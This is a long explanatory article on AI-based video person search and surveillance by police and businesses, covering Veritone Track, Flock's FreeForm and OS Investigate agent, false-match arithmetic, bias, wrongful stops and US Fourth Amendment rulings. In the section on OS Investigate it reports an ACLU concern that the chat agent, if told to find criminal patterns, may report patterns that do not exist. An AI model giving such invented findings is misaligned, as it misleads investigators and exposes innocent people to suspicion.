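To find out how a product performs at a particular site, testers would have to send known people past its cameras, search for them and for people who were never there, and count the errors. Neither the trade-press test of Avigilon's product nor the French inspectorates' report gives such a count. The inspectorates relied on interviews with users, who considered BriefCam effective.

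### A small error rate in a large city

The *false-match rate* is the share of other people's tracks that the software wrongly returns as matches. Suppose a product has a rate of 1 in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. The imaginary city records 2.4 million tracks a day. The wanted person left 20 of them, and the software finds 16.

false hits = 2,400,000 × 1/10,000 = 240

share of hits that are right = 16 ÷ (16 + 240) ≈ 6%

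The software is wrong about only one track in 10,000, but about 94% of its hits show someone other than the target, because there are so many more tracks of other people. If the target was out of town that day, the software still returns about 240 hits, all of them wrong.

If the investigator knows roughly where and when the person was, the search might cover only 20,000 tracks, 10 of them the target's. The same software would then return 8 true hits and 2 false ones, so 80% of the hits would be right. Widening the search lowers that share. At the same false-hit rate, searching the 72 million tracks in a 30-day index would produce about 7,200 false hits.

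The false-match rate would have to fall to about 1 in 150,000 for half of the hits in the one-day, citywide search to be right. A stricter similarity threshold can lower the rate, but it also throws out some true sightings.

False hits will mostly show people who resemble the target, whereas the calculation spreads errors evenly over the population. A close lookalike may produce a hit at every camera on the way to work, and the operator then sees a plausible route that belongs entirely to the wrong person. If 15 sightings that fit together all depend on the same grey coat, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15.

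### Stops and arrests

The best-known wrongful arrests in this area began with other kinds of software. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, after face recognition had matched a grainy still from the shop's camera with his old driving-licence photograph. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams in a lawsuit, a security contractor who had seen only video of the theft then picked the photograph out of a line-up. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face-recognition result or a line-up that directly follows one.

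Licence-plate readers have led to armed stops. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a US appeals court described how a reader got one digit of Denise Green's plate wrong and reported her car as stolen. That number belonged to a grey truck, but Green was driving a dark red Lexus. An officer stopped her without reading the plate, and police held her at gunpoint. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police forced Brittney Gilliam and four girls to lie on the ground because their car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

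People outside the police would find it harder to recognise a wrongful stop that began with an appearance search. Between 2015 and 2023, French investigators never mentioned the use of BriefCam in case files. Duthe and colleagues explain that investigators added the original images to the file, but not the thumbnails that had led them there. BriefCam's log of its use was deleted after 365 days. A defence lawyer reading the file would see that an officer had found the client on video, but not that software had picked the client out of thousands of passers-by. The number of known cases is therefore a poor guide to how often these wrongful stops happen.

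### Differences by skin colour and sex

There is good evidence that face recognition makes more errors on some groups of people than on others. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False matches were also more common for women than for men. These gaps varied a lot between algorithms and tended to be smaller in the most accurate ones.

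These figures apply to products that search by face. They may not hold for a search by clothing and build, where the model uses different features and is trained on different pictures. The headline scores for re-identification, rank-1 and mAP, don't show differences between groups either, because they average over everybody in the test, so a model could score 97% and still do much worse for one group.

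There are reasons to expect accuracy to differ between groups of people. The widely used Market-1501 and CUHK03 collections come from university campuses in China, where the people and their clothes are not typical of a European or African city. Balasubramanian also tested CLIP-ReID on a collection whose creators describe it as a benchmark for people in modest attire. Its mAP was 14%, compared with 66% on MSMT17. Balasubramanian attributes the difficulty of these pictures to hidden bodies, changing light and unusual angles, so the result does not isolate the effect of clothing. But if long, loose garments do make people harder to tell apart, women who wear them for religious reasons would be more likely to appear in searches for someone else.

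Even a well-narrowed search can go wrong for this reason. Suppose the software's false-match rate is ten times higher for one group, and the 20,000 tracks in the earlier example all come from a neighbourhood where that group lives. The search would return 20 false hits instead of 2, and the share of correct hits would fall from 80% to 29%.

### Does a human check catch the mistakes?

Police forces and vendors reply that a hit is only a lead. Duthe and colleagues make this argument about BriefCam, writing that the investigator chooses the search criteria and then weighs the results against witness statements, forensic traces and phone records. They add that, legally, an automated result can never replace the human decision.

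How much protection this gives depends on what the person checks. Phone records or a bank-card payment can show that the man the software matched was somewhere else, because they don't depend on how he looks. Looking at the pictures again is a much weaker test. The software has already picked out the people who look most like the target, so the person checking has to tell apart people who are easy to confuse. The Home Office review of research on watching video found that people make such mistakes even without software.

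In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how accurately people check the results of a system that screens passport applications. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces the software had found, and decided whether the same person was on the list. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, so the right training and experience can help.

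The order of the list also affects people's decisions. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) gave fingerprint examiners lists of candidates from a computer search, after secretly changing the position of the true match. The examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top, and more likely to miss a true match further down. Matching fingerprints or faces is different from matching people by their clothes, but appearance search also requires a person to pick from a ranked list.

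The human check in the Detroit case failed because the contractor compared Williams with the same video that the software had used. A rule that a person must confirm every hit would have changed nothing there, because the police needed evidence that did not depend on resemblance. The rule would have made a difference in San Francisco, where an officer could have caught the error by reading the plate.

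Duthe and colleagues found that neither the police nor BriefCam's distributor had arranged any training for the software's French users, most of whom learned on the job.

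## Who uses these systems, and what can they do with them?

Police forces, prosecutors, universities, shops and offices all use software that can search video for a person. The products differ most in what the operator needs to know before starting. An investigator using Avigilon's search needs a picture or description of someone, and can search only footage from the organisation's cameras. The American company Flock Safety is testing a tool that lets a police officer start with a neighbourhood and the last 14 days, without having a particular person in mind.

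### Inside one organisation's cameras

In the storeroom theft from the trade-press test, the investigator worked for the owner of the cameras, knew roughly when the theft happened, and could not have followed the suspect beyond the property. Most searches with Avigilon or BriefCam in a business or on a campus have these limits. Genetec, a Canadian maker of video management systems, has let customers run BriefCam's analytics inside its control-room software. French police, who ran BriefCam on seized recordings, could combine video from several owners, but only for the case they were investigating.

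Ownership, rather than technology, limits a search to one property. Two neighbouring shops with compatible software could search each other's video as easily as their own if they agreed to share it. Flock Safety, best known for its licence-plate readers, sells this kind of sharing. Its product page, *Flock FreeForm*, offers authorised users a search of footage from participating campuses, businesses and neighbouring properties, and lists shops' security teams among the intended customers. Flock also runs a network through which private companies can work together on crime. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Maine fears that companies will use it to circulate blacklists. A shopper wrongly suspected by one store could then have trouble in others.

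### Following people without their faces

Police can use Veritone Track without a camera network. They can load footage from body cameras, drones and YouTube, along with clips that residents send in from phones and doorbell cameras, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition bans* (2025). The user specifies body size, gender, hair colour and style, shoes, clothing and accessories. The software finds people who match and can arrange the sightings into a timeline across places and cameras. When Veritone demonstrated Track to the magazine, its examples included footage of subway stations and of the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, which many people in the crowd filmed. Veritone says Track can also follow vehicles.

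Veritone's Track had 400 customers in May 2025, including state and local police departments and universities across the United States. Federal prosecutors began using it in criminal investigations in August 2024. The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense used other Veritone software, but the company did not say which of their offices, if any, had Track. Veritone has since reported 21 new state, local and education customers in the first quarter of 2026, but that figure covers all its products, so it doesn't show how fast Track is spreading.

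Veritone's chief executive, Ryan Steelberg, told MIT Technology Review that the company conceived Track to help find suspects where it isn't allowed to track faces. The software also works when a face is hidden or turned away. The Marshall Project (2025), a criminal-justice news organisation, lists analysis that avoids faces among the ways police departments can get round face-recognition rules. Nobody has shown that departments use Track for this purpose, and MIT Technology Review could not establish whether any police force had adopted it where face recognition is banned.

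Jon Gacek, who runs Veritone's public-sector business, calls Track a "culling tool" that picks out the important parts of a video, and denies that it is for general surveillance. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, replies that police may now comb through video they would never have bothered with before. He gives the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter, and so has the same profile every day. The accuracy tests on changed clothes suggest that a person who owns one coat could be traceable for months, while a person with several would be hard to find again the next day.

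Track users can't search by skin colour, but a Veritone spokesperson said that the algorithm uses skin tone to tell people apart. Skin tone can therefore still affect which people appear together in the results.

In May 2025 Track worked only on recorded video, and Steelberg said a live version was less than a year away. Intel's July 2026 product brief, *AI-Driven Video Analysis for Investigative Workflows*, still describes a tool for recorded video. Steelberg also said that several court cases then in progress included evidence from Track, but he would not name them, so the public cannot judge its record in solving crimes.

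### Typing a description, or waiting for one

Flock has about 120,000 cameras in the United States. They are best known as license plate readers, but some can also record people on foot. Police search that footage with a tool called FreeForm. An officer types a description in ordinary words, and the software picks out people who seem to match it.

Police have run such searches at least hundreds of times, according to data behind 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*. Officers typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned race or signs of a person's politics. One search from the same data, reported in Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise*, was for a white woman with blonde hair and described her shirt, shorts and shoes in detail.

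The last description might fit only one woman in a small town on a given afternoon, but "person on skateboard" will fit every skateboarder who passed. A text search alone finds people who match a description. To follow one of them, the officer has to compare the pictures and decide which show the same person, or run a second search that starts from an image.

The person searches also cover fewer cameras than Flock's vehicle searches. 404 Media found some that covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Its article *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* describes how a Texas sheriff's office searched more than 80,000 Flock cameras across the country for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety. An officer used another AI product, Axon's Draft One, to help write the police report, including a summary of a discussion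 about the legal position.

Police use these tools for more than serious crime. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which officers gave loitering as the reason for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. Some of those people may have been preparing a burglary, but loitering only means standing or being parked in one place. Before such software, few officers would have spent an afternoon going through video to find that.

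Flock's watch lists use the same kind of description to search live video. An officer can mark part of a city, and the software then monitors the video cameras there until somebody who fits the description appears, according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*, which summarises reporting by WIRED from September 2026. The article's example is "person wearing scrubs", which outside a hospital would match staff at every change of shift. A watch list needs no photograph or name, and police could act on an alert while the person was still on the street. An officer searching recordings can compare all the candidates before approaching anyone, but one responding to a live alert may see only the first person who fits.

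### Control rooms that join the cameras

Hundreds of American police departments have a *real-time crime centre*, a control room that brings together live video and other data from across a city. Many now run it on AI software such as Fusus, from Axon, which also makes Tasers and police body cameras. Fusus combines body-camera and dashboard-camera video with emergency-call records, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras, including cameras that private businesses choose to connect (NPR, *Flock is catching flak*, 2026). Just over 100 agencies had Fusus in 2024, and Axon says the number has since more than doubled.

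The main attraction for police is that they no longer have to switch between programs. Benjamin Weir, a captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could use 40 separate systems, but that doing so would slow them down. After a man shot a police officer and fled in Greenville County, South Carolina, the sheriff's office found him by combining the city's surveillance video with licence-plate data. Lieutenant Quincy Whitner credits Fusus with helping to make that possible.

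Stanford Law School's *Charley Moore* (2026), a summary of a talk by an Axon product manager, describes police resolving a hit-and-run in 20 minutes with Fusus and a trial version of Lightpost, Axon's plate reader for streetlights. These are real benefits, and speed mattered in the Greenville case because an armed man was at large. But police and vendors choose which cases to publicize, and they don't report how many searches failed. Plate data also helped in both cases, so they are weak evidence of how well police can find a person on foot.

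Michelle Iezzi, of the police department in Montgomery County, Maryland, told NPR that people who are "not up to no good" have no reason to worry because officers aren't looking at them. That may be true of her department, but it doesn't fit the loitering searches, in which officers pulled footage of people for hanging around. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, is more worried about control rooms than about the license plate readers that have caused most of the public anger, because a control room also gives police video analytics and drones and lets them go back through old recordings.

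### Starting without a suspect

In OS Investigate, the tool that Flock is testing, an officer types a request and a chat-style agent searches such records for an answer. WIRED's Dhruv Mehrotra and Dell Cameron, working with a security researcher who uses the name Buchodi, reconstructed the tool in August 2026 from files exposed through Flock's login pages, according to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*. They could read the prompts, search forms and intended workflows, but they could not run the tool and did not see the model's underlying instructions or the checks on Flock's servers. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what Flock has designed, but they can't show how accurate the answers are or which requests the servers would refuse.

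Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports that the tool comes with 69 prewritten prompts, which officers can edit before sending. Some begin with ordinary police work. For example, an officer who has a plate number can ask which other vehicles were seen near that car. Nineteen of the prompts that WIRED examined look for patterns, and 14 need no plate, name or physical description.

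For a prompt of that last kind, the officer fills in a place, a period and a behaviour. One prompt finds vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days. Another lists the vehicles seen most often in a neighbourhood at a certain time of day over the past 14 days, to find possible witnesses. With a third, the officer can map the homes of everyone arrested more than twice in two years and request a detailed "workup" on three of them.

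The agent can then link a plate to a person by connecting vehicle scans with police case files, arrest records, emergency-call logs, ballistics results and commercial identity databases. These can supply a name, an address, relatives, phone numbers and online accounts. Avigilon's access-card feature similarly gets a name from a record rather than a face, but its operator starts with one employee, while an officer using OS Investigate may get the names of everyone whose car fitted the pattern.

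Flock's tool can also use a physical description alone to search for people on foot in an area drawn on a map, according to Engadget's *Flock is testing a new AI tool that tracks and identifies people*.

Like a citywide appearance search, the shopping prompt would return mostly innocent people. Suppose a town has 20,000 private cars and 5% of them stop at three shops in three days. The search returns 1,000 cars. If five belong to a gang of shoplifters, the other 995 belong to ordinary shoppers. The tool leaves out buses, lorries, trailers and business-owned vans. This removes some obvious false leads, but nearly everyone left is a private motorist. A courier who delivers parcels in a family car would still be on the list.

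The witness prompt has a more sympathetic purpose. After a shooting, people who drive down the street every evening may well have seen something, and detectives look for the same people when they knock on doors. But the prompt doesn't require an officer to name a crime. Without one, it produces a list of people regularly seen in a neighbourhood, with the means to look up who they are.

Even people in law enforcement disagree about the witness search. A serving officer told WIRED that it made him "slightly uncomfortable", but that police need every tool available. Noel Pichardo, a former officer, thought it proved that Flock "literally tracks people". Buchodi expected it to flag a lot of innocent activity but also to be quite useful to investigators. Chad Marlow of the ACLU worries that if an officer tells the agent to find criminal patterns, instead of asking whether there are any, it may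 report patterns even if none exist.

Some of these searches predate the OS Investigate agent. The ACLU had already criticised Flock features that list vehicles often seen together, or seen at several chosen locations, saying that the features use cameras to "generate suspicion" where police had none. OS Investigate makes such searches easier to request and combines the results with far more records.

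Flock says it is developing the tool with a small group of police partners, that the tool is separate from its plate-reader product, and that the features may change before any wider release. It did not dispute the features WIRED described. For years, Flock had told the public that its cameras could not identify or track individuals. That claim is hard to maintain for a system that can attach a driver's name and relatives to a series of sightings.

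### The British search for suspicious journeys

British police are already trying out searches by travel pattern on real drivers. The country has more than 12,000 fixed and nearly 1,900 mobile number-plate cameras, which record over 100 million vehicle locations a day. Until recently, police used them to raise an alert when a wanted car went past, or to check whether a known car had been near a crime. A new app called "find and profile" uses machine learning to pick out journeys that look suspicious. Wilding, of Liberty Investigates, and Hymas, of the Telegraph, revealed the app from police documents in *Police given AI tech to track ‘suspicious’ car journeys*.

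Police built the app to find "county lines" gangs, which move drugs along the road network. A regional organised crime unit in north-west England tried it first, with Home Office money. Three of the nine such units in England and Wales later had it. The documents describe plans for a national version and mention that the app could be used against other types of crime.

Chief Constable Chris Todd, who chairs the police chiefs' data and analytics board, calls the project a small-scale test on a very small part of the plate data, overseen by an ethics panel. The police's own data-protection assessment says the project may collect millions of registrations. Both can be true, because 1% of a single day's records is a million sightings. The risk for drivers depends on how many innocent journeys resemble a drug run. A nurse who works shifts in two towns, or a parent who drives a child between two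 homes, might make the same trip at odd hours every week. The police and Home Office replies that Wilding and Hymas quote don't include how many gang members were caught or how many other drivers were stopped.

Jake Hurfurt, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, warns of "mission creep", the gradual spread of a tool to new uses. He points out that number-plate cameras began as a counter-terrorism measure and now help enforce driving rules. Todd says police may consider using the system for other types of crime if the pilot succeeds.

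### Use against minorities and protesters

In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, the authorities searched for suspicious patterns as part of a campaign of mass detention. Human Rights Watch (2019), in *China's Algorithms of Repression*, examined the phone app that connected officials to the region's central police database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform tracked people through their phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flagged those who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to somebody else or left their home area without permission. Officials then investigated these people and sent some to detention camps.

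Xinjiang's network included cameras that could recognise faces, but many of the patterns that brought people under suspicion came from phones, meters and checkpoints. Clothing is not known to have played any part. The platform resembles OS Investigate more than appearance search, since it too joins separate records and picks out people whose behaviour fits a pattern. The most serious difference is what the authorities did once people had been picked out, with no court able to stop them.

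Elsewhere in China, police used cameras to pick out Uyghurs as a group. Paul Mozur reported in the New York Times in 2019 that a system in the city of Sanmenxia had checked 500,000 times in one month whether people were Uyghur. The software analysed faces but returned an ethnic category rather than a name, so this was an attribute search for ethnicity. The following year, the trade publication IPVM found a test report by the Chinese company Huawei on software that could raise an alarm when it detected a Uyghur on camera. Huawei said it was only a test. Technically, such an alarm works like a watch list for a person in scrubs. TechRadar reports that Flock blocks search terms for race, ethnicity and religion. However, the searches for a "white woman" suggest that some have got through.

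Moscow's police have used face recognition against individual protesters. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the city's metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of the protest on the messaging service Telegram, worked out who he was, collected video from metro stations and arrested him in the metro a week later. Glukhin said that they had used face recognition both to identify and to catch him. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his claim, because nothing else explained how they had done it so quickly, and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. In 2023, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that cameras with face recognition had played a part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters.

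There is no comparable public record of a state tracing protesters by their clothes. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because French investigators used BriefCam for eight years without mentioning it in a case file. Protesters who expect face recognition often wear masks, but a mask does little against software that matches a coat, bag and shoes. The software may also find the same person in footage from earlier in the day, before they put the mask on.

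## When does searching footage become mass surveillance?

Xinjiang's police platform was clearly mass surveillance, and a shop searching footage for whoever robbed its storeroom is not conducting it. Most uses of person search in Europe and America fall between these cases, and the debate about them is largely about how much effort a search takes. Police have been able to watch recordings for decades, but critics say that once a search takes minutes, video kept in case of a crime becomes a record of where everybody has been.

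### The price of following someone

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy had been practical. Following someone for weeks took a large team, so police rarely did it. Alito gave no figures for the cost of such surveillance, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) calculated them in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*.

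Bankston and Soltani started with the cost of an FBI agent. Salary, benefits and a supplement for long hours came to about $131,000 a year, or $50 for each working hour. A covert tail needs about five agents, so that one of them has a clear path whichever way the target turns. They counted only the added cost of each new investigation, such as wages, fuel and service fees, and left out the cost of buying equipment and reviewing the results.

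| Method | Cost per hour, over 1 day | Cost per hour, over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the target's car | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

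From these figures, Bankston and Soltani proposed a rule of thumb. Under it, a new technique that costs a tenth as much as the old one or less violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the law should replace the protection that expense used to give. Beepers cost a little over a third as much as following someone with five cars, and the Supreme Court let police use them on public roads without a warrant. GPS cost about 300 times less than a beeper, and five justices objected to it. Bankston and Soltani derived the rule from these cases, so its agreement with them doesn't test it. They also admit that drawing the line at ten is somewhat arbitrary.

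Their comparison of agent numbers is harder to dispute. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people covertly with teams of five would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau employed.

Applying the method to video means adding back the cost of review, because the cameras are already running and almost all the expense is in watching the recordings. Suppose police want to follow a man through eight hours of recordings from 20 cameras. An investigator playing the 160 hours of video at double speed needs 80 hours, which costs $4,000, or $500 for each hour of the man's day. That is twice the cost of having five agents tail him. If the footage is already indexed and the search takes two hours, including checking the results, the cost falls to $100, or $12.50 for each hour of his day.

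The two hours are a guess, but the software would pass the tenfold mark as long as the job took eight hours or less. The thirtyfold saving that Thales claims for its own software would also pass it. At $50 an hour, the manual search for the missing girl Lina would have cost more than $15,000.

Even an inaccurate product is cheap for the police to use. The one-day search of the imaginary city returned 240 false hits, which an officer spending ten seconds on each picture could check in 40 minutes, for about $33. Most of the harm from the product's mistakes falls on the strangers in the pictures.

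One objection is that the rule treats efficiency as wrongdoing. Bankston and Soltani answer that they welcome better policing, but that a radical increase in police power requires new legal limits to prevent abuse. Their answer only partly meets the objection for video. A shop that searches its own eight cameras may also save more than nine-tenths of the labour, and nobody would call that mass surveillance. The fall in cost shows that an old limit has gone, but how much this matters depends on what the cameras cover and whom the operator can look up.

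### What many sightings reveal

A picture of a woman at a bus stop reveals very little, but if she passes 20 cameras a day, a 30-day index holds 600 tracks of her. Arranged by time, they might show when she leaves home, where she sometimes spends the night, which clinic she visits and who walks beside her. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this point in *Jones* by listing trips most people would consider private, including visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic and a criminal defence lawyer. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory because the pieces together reveal something that no single piece does.

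Real networks vary widely in how many pieces they collect. Two Virginia drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city of Norfolk over its Flock licence-plate readers. The local public broadcaster, WHRO (2026), reported that the cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months and Arrington's 325 times. That is about 3.5 and 2.4 photographs a day. Phone-mast records in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2018 gave 101 locations a day, and Google's more precise location service typically gave 720. Three photographs a day at well-chosen junctions could reveal where someone works and worships, but not much of what they did in between.

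Person search is also worse than plate readers at linking one day's records to the next, because most people change their clothes. If the software can't connect Tuesday's red jacket with Wednesday's grey coat, the woman's 600 tracks look like 30 different people, each seen on one day. The mosaic argument is therefore stronger against plate readers and face recognition than against a search by clothing alone. But a single day can include the visit to the clinic, and one face match or access-card record is enough to attach her name to that day's tracks.

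### Recording first, suspecting later

Police had to choose a target before they could tail somebody or tap a phone. With an index, the recording already exists, so they can start from a place and choose a target later. *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court case about phones, is an example. In 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security video showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police did not know his name. They got a warrant ordering Google to list the phones within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery.

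Google found 19 users and supplied their locations without names. Police picked nine of them and received two hours of movements for each, including places outside the circle. The data showed trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. Police then asked for three names, and one was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

An officer could do much the same with a video index by drawing a circle around a shop and asking who walked past. Police in the Virginia case were investigating a robbery, but they can use Flock's pattern prompts to search without a crime to investigate.

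People lose some privacy even if no officer ever opens their tracks, because their privacy then depends on choices that police make later. Someone who walks past a camera today can't know what will interest the police later, or who will be in charge of them. In Midlothian, most of the 19 remained anonymous, but according to a concurring opinion by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, officers first asked for the fuller data on all 19 and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

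### The big magnifying glass

French investigators have described BriefCam as a "big magnifying glass". On this view, the software helps police examine evidence they already hold lawfully, and any officer could have seen whatever it finds. This is the best argument for person search, and the comparison fits French practice quite well, since investigators ran the software only on recordings seized for a case.

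Defenders also point out that the streets are public. People on a pavement accept that others will see them, and it would be odd to give a robber a right not to appear on a shop's camera. This is a good answer to objections about a single camera or sighting. It is less convincing for a month of sightings, because the passers-by who saw the woman at the bus stop did not also see her at the clinic, and most of them soon forgot her.

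The argument that a detective could watch the same tapes is harder to answer, since it seems strange to accept 80 hours of watching but not two hours of searching. The difference is how many searches police will carry out. With 1,000 hours available, a force could trace 12 people by hand, at 80 hours each, or 500 with software. Some of the extra searches would solve assaults that police now drop for lack of time. Others would resemble the loitering searches in Flock's logs, which police would probably not run if they could trace only 12 people.

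Defenders also say that the search has a specific target and takes place after a crime. Where that is true, it removes most of the worry that suspicion comes only after surveillance. But the software doesn't enforce either condition. The French police were working from a case file, which limited their search, and a department with a permanent index needs some other rule to limit its searches in the same way.

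Finally, a search can clear the innocent. If a witness wrongly picks out a man as the attacker, tracing him on other cameras may show that he was across town. Short retention periods can destroy this evidence, and nobody can tell in advance who will need an alibi. The defence must be able to run or request a search before the video is deleted, but police don't need to be able to search for anyone they like, since the man with the alibi would gladly consent. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, sided with the drivers in the Norfolk case in Wasserman's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Innocence Project* (2026), so it does not think the chance to clear innocent people settles the matter.

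### Where American courts have drawn the line

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but it doesn't restrict a shop searching footage from its own cameras. Courts generally ask whether police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. If so, the police carried out a "search" and usually needed a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Police can therefore still use a method that a court has ruled is a search, subject to these limits.

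For a long time, movements in public fell outside this protection. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers hid a beeper in a container of chloroform and followed the car carrying it from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not a search because anyone could have watched the car on the road. It added that different principles might apply if police became able to watch any citizen around the clock.

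*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the first big departure in a case about stored records. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack shops obtained phone-mast records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The records placed him only within areas of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. The majority stressed that the records followed people into private places, covered everyone and let police trace past movements. But the majority also wrote that the ruling did not call into question conventional tools such as security cameras, a statement police departments have quoted ever since. Carpenter's own conviction stood because an appeals court found that the officers had relied in good faith on the law at the time, but the precedent remains in force.

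#### Planes over Baltimore

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) is the case that most resembles cross-camera search. In 2020, a contractor flew planes over Baltimore that photographed about 90% of the city once a second, for up to 12 hours a day in good weather. The contractor kept the pictures for 45 days. People appeared only as dots, and analysts could follow a dot backwards or forwards from the scene of a serious crime.

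The city argued that nobody could recognise a person from a dot and that every track ended at nightfall. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held, by eight votes to seven, that using the pictures was a search, because police could work out who a dot was from where it spent the night and could link the tracks to cameras and plate readers on the ground. The dissenters thought that short, anonymous tracks in public were very different from the records in *Carpenter*.

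The programme had ended by then, but the ruling still binds federal trial courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. It undercuts the claim that a search is harmless because it uses no names or faces. Ground cameras show much more of a person than a dot, though they leave larger gaps between sightings.

#### One camera for a long time

Courts disagree about whether police conduct a search when they use a camera on a utility pole to watch one address. In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), federal agents had recorded the outside of an Illinois house with three cameras for about 18 months. The Seventh Circuit found no search, although the judges were uneasy about where the technology was leading. The same year, in *People v. Tafoya*, Colorado's highest court held that three months of continuous recording of a man's fenced yard was a search. In *United States v. Moore-Bush*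 (2022), the First Circuit split three to three on whether eight months of video of a Massachusetts house was a search, but the judges agreed that prosecutors could use the evidence.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Illinois and Massachusetts cases, so the answer still depends on the state and the circuit. These rulings also offer little guidance on city camera networks. A pole camera continuously records a single front door, while cross-camera search is useful because it combines brief sightings from many places.

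#### Norfolk's plate readers

Norfolk installed 176 Flock cameras in 2023. Its police chief said it would be "difficult to drive anywhere of any distance" without passing one, according to the Institute for Justice, the law firm representing Schmidt and Arrington. When they sued, officers could download a car's sightings for 30 days without a warrant, and could see sightings from other cities' Flock cameras.

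Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city in January 2026. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* explains that Davis found the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements, which was the test in the Baltimore case. He left open the possibility of a different answer later. WHRO reported that he called the point at which such a network would go too far "elusive" but said that in Norfolk it was "not today".

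The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit, and Soyfer and Frommer's *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) was filed in April. The appeal was still pending in October. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* page presents one of the arguments on the drivers' side, that plate readers feed linked databases with the movements of people who are not under suspicion. The Fourth Circuit now has to decide how far its Baltimore ruling applies to cameras on the ground.

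#### Two hours of phone data

In June 2026, six of the nine justices agreed in the Midlothian case that police had conducted a search when they obtained Chatrie's locations from Google. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to count. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that even a short period can show who visited a psychiatrist or attended a political rally. She added that a small extract does not make the intrusion small when officials can choose it from an "all-encompassing database". She also pointed out that a time limit would raise awkward questions, such as whether an officer could take six hours of data, pause for half an hour and take six more.

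Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asking why an hour or two of digital tracking should be a search if an officer could follow the same man for as long without it being one. He preferred to treat the location history as Chatrie's own property. Alito, in dissent, thought that two hours of location data around a public place fell far short of the records in *Carpenter*, and warned that the majority's reasoning would extend to all digital surveillance. The Supreme Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the Fourth Circuit, which may also uphold Chatrie's conviction on the ground that police acted in good faith.

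The reasoning about databases in *Carpenter* fits a video index closely, because an officer who asks for two hours of a woman's movements is also choosing from a record of everybody. But the majority distinguished *Knotts* partly because that surveillance stayed on public roads, while people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices. Gorsuch's property-based approach would not help her much either, since the footage belongs to whoever owns the cameras.

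Trial judges have reached opposite conclusions about plate readers. In May 2026, a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, looked up a car with California plates and found more than 50 sightings across several states in a month. The deputy typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as the reasons for the search, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma* (2026). The deputy then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

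Judge Sara Hill threw out the drug evidence on October 1, citing *Chatrie* repeatedly. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, reports that Hill answered the public-roads argument by saying that phones also move through places where people can see their owners. In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score Fourth Amendment win as courts split*, reports that Lewis wrote that a plate reader gives only a "snapshot" of a car that happens to pass, and that a court must not speculate about what Flock may be able to do later.

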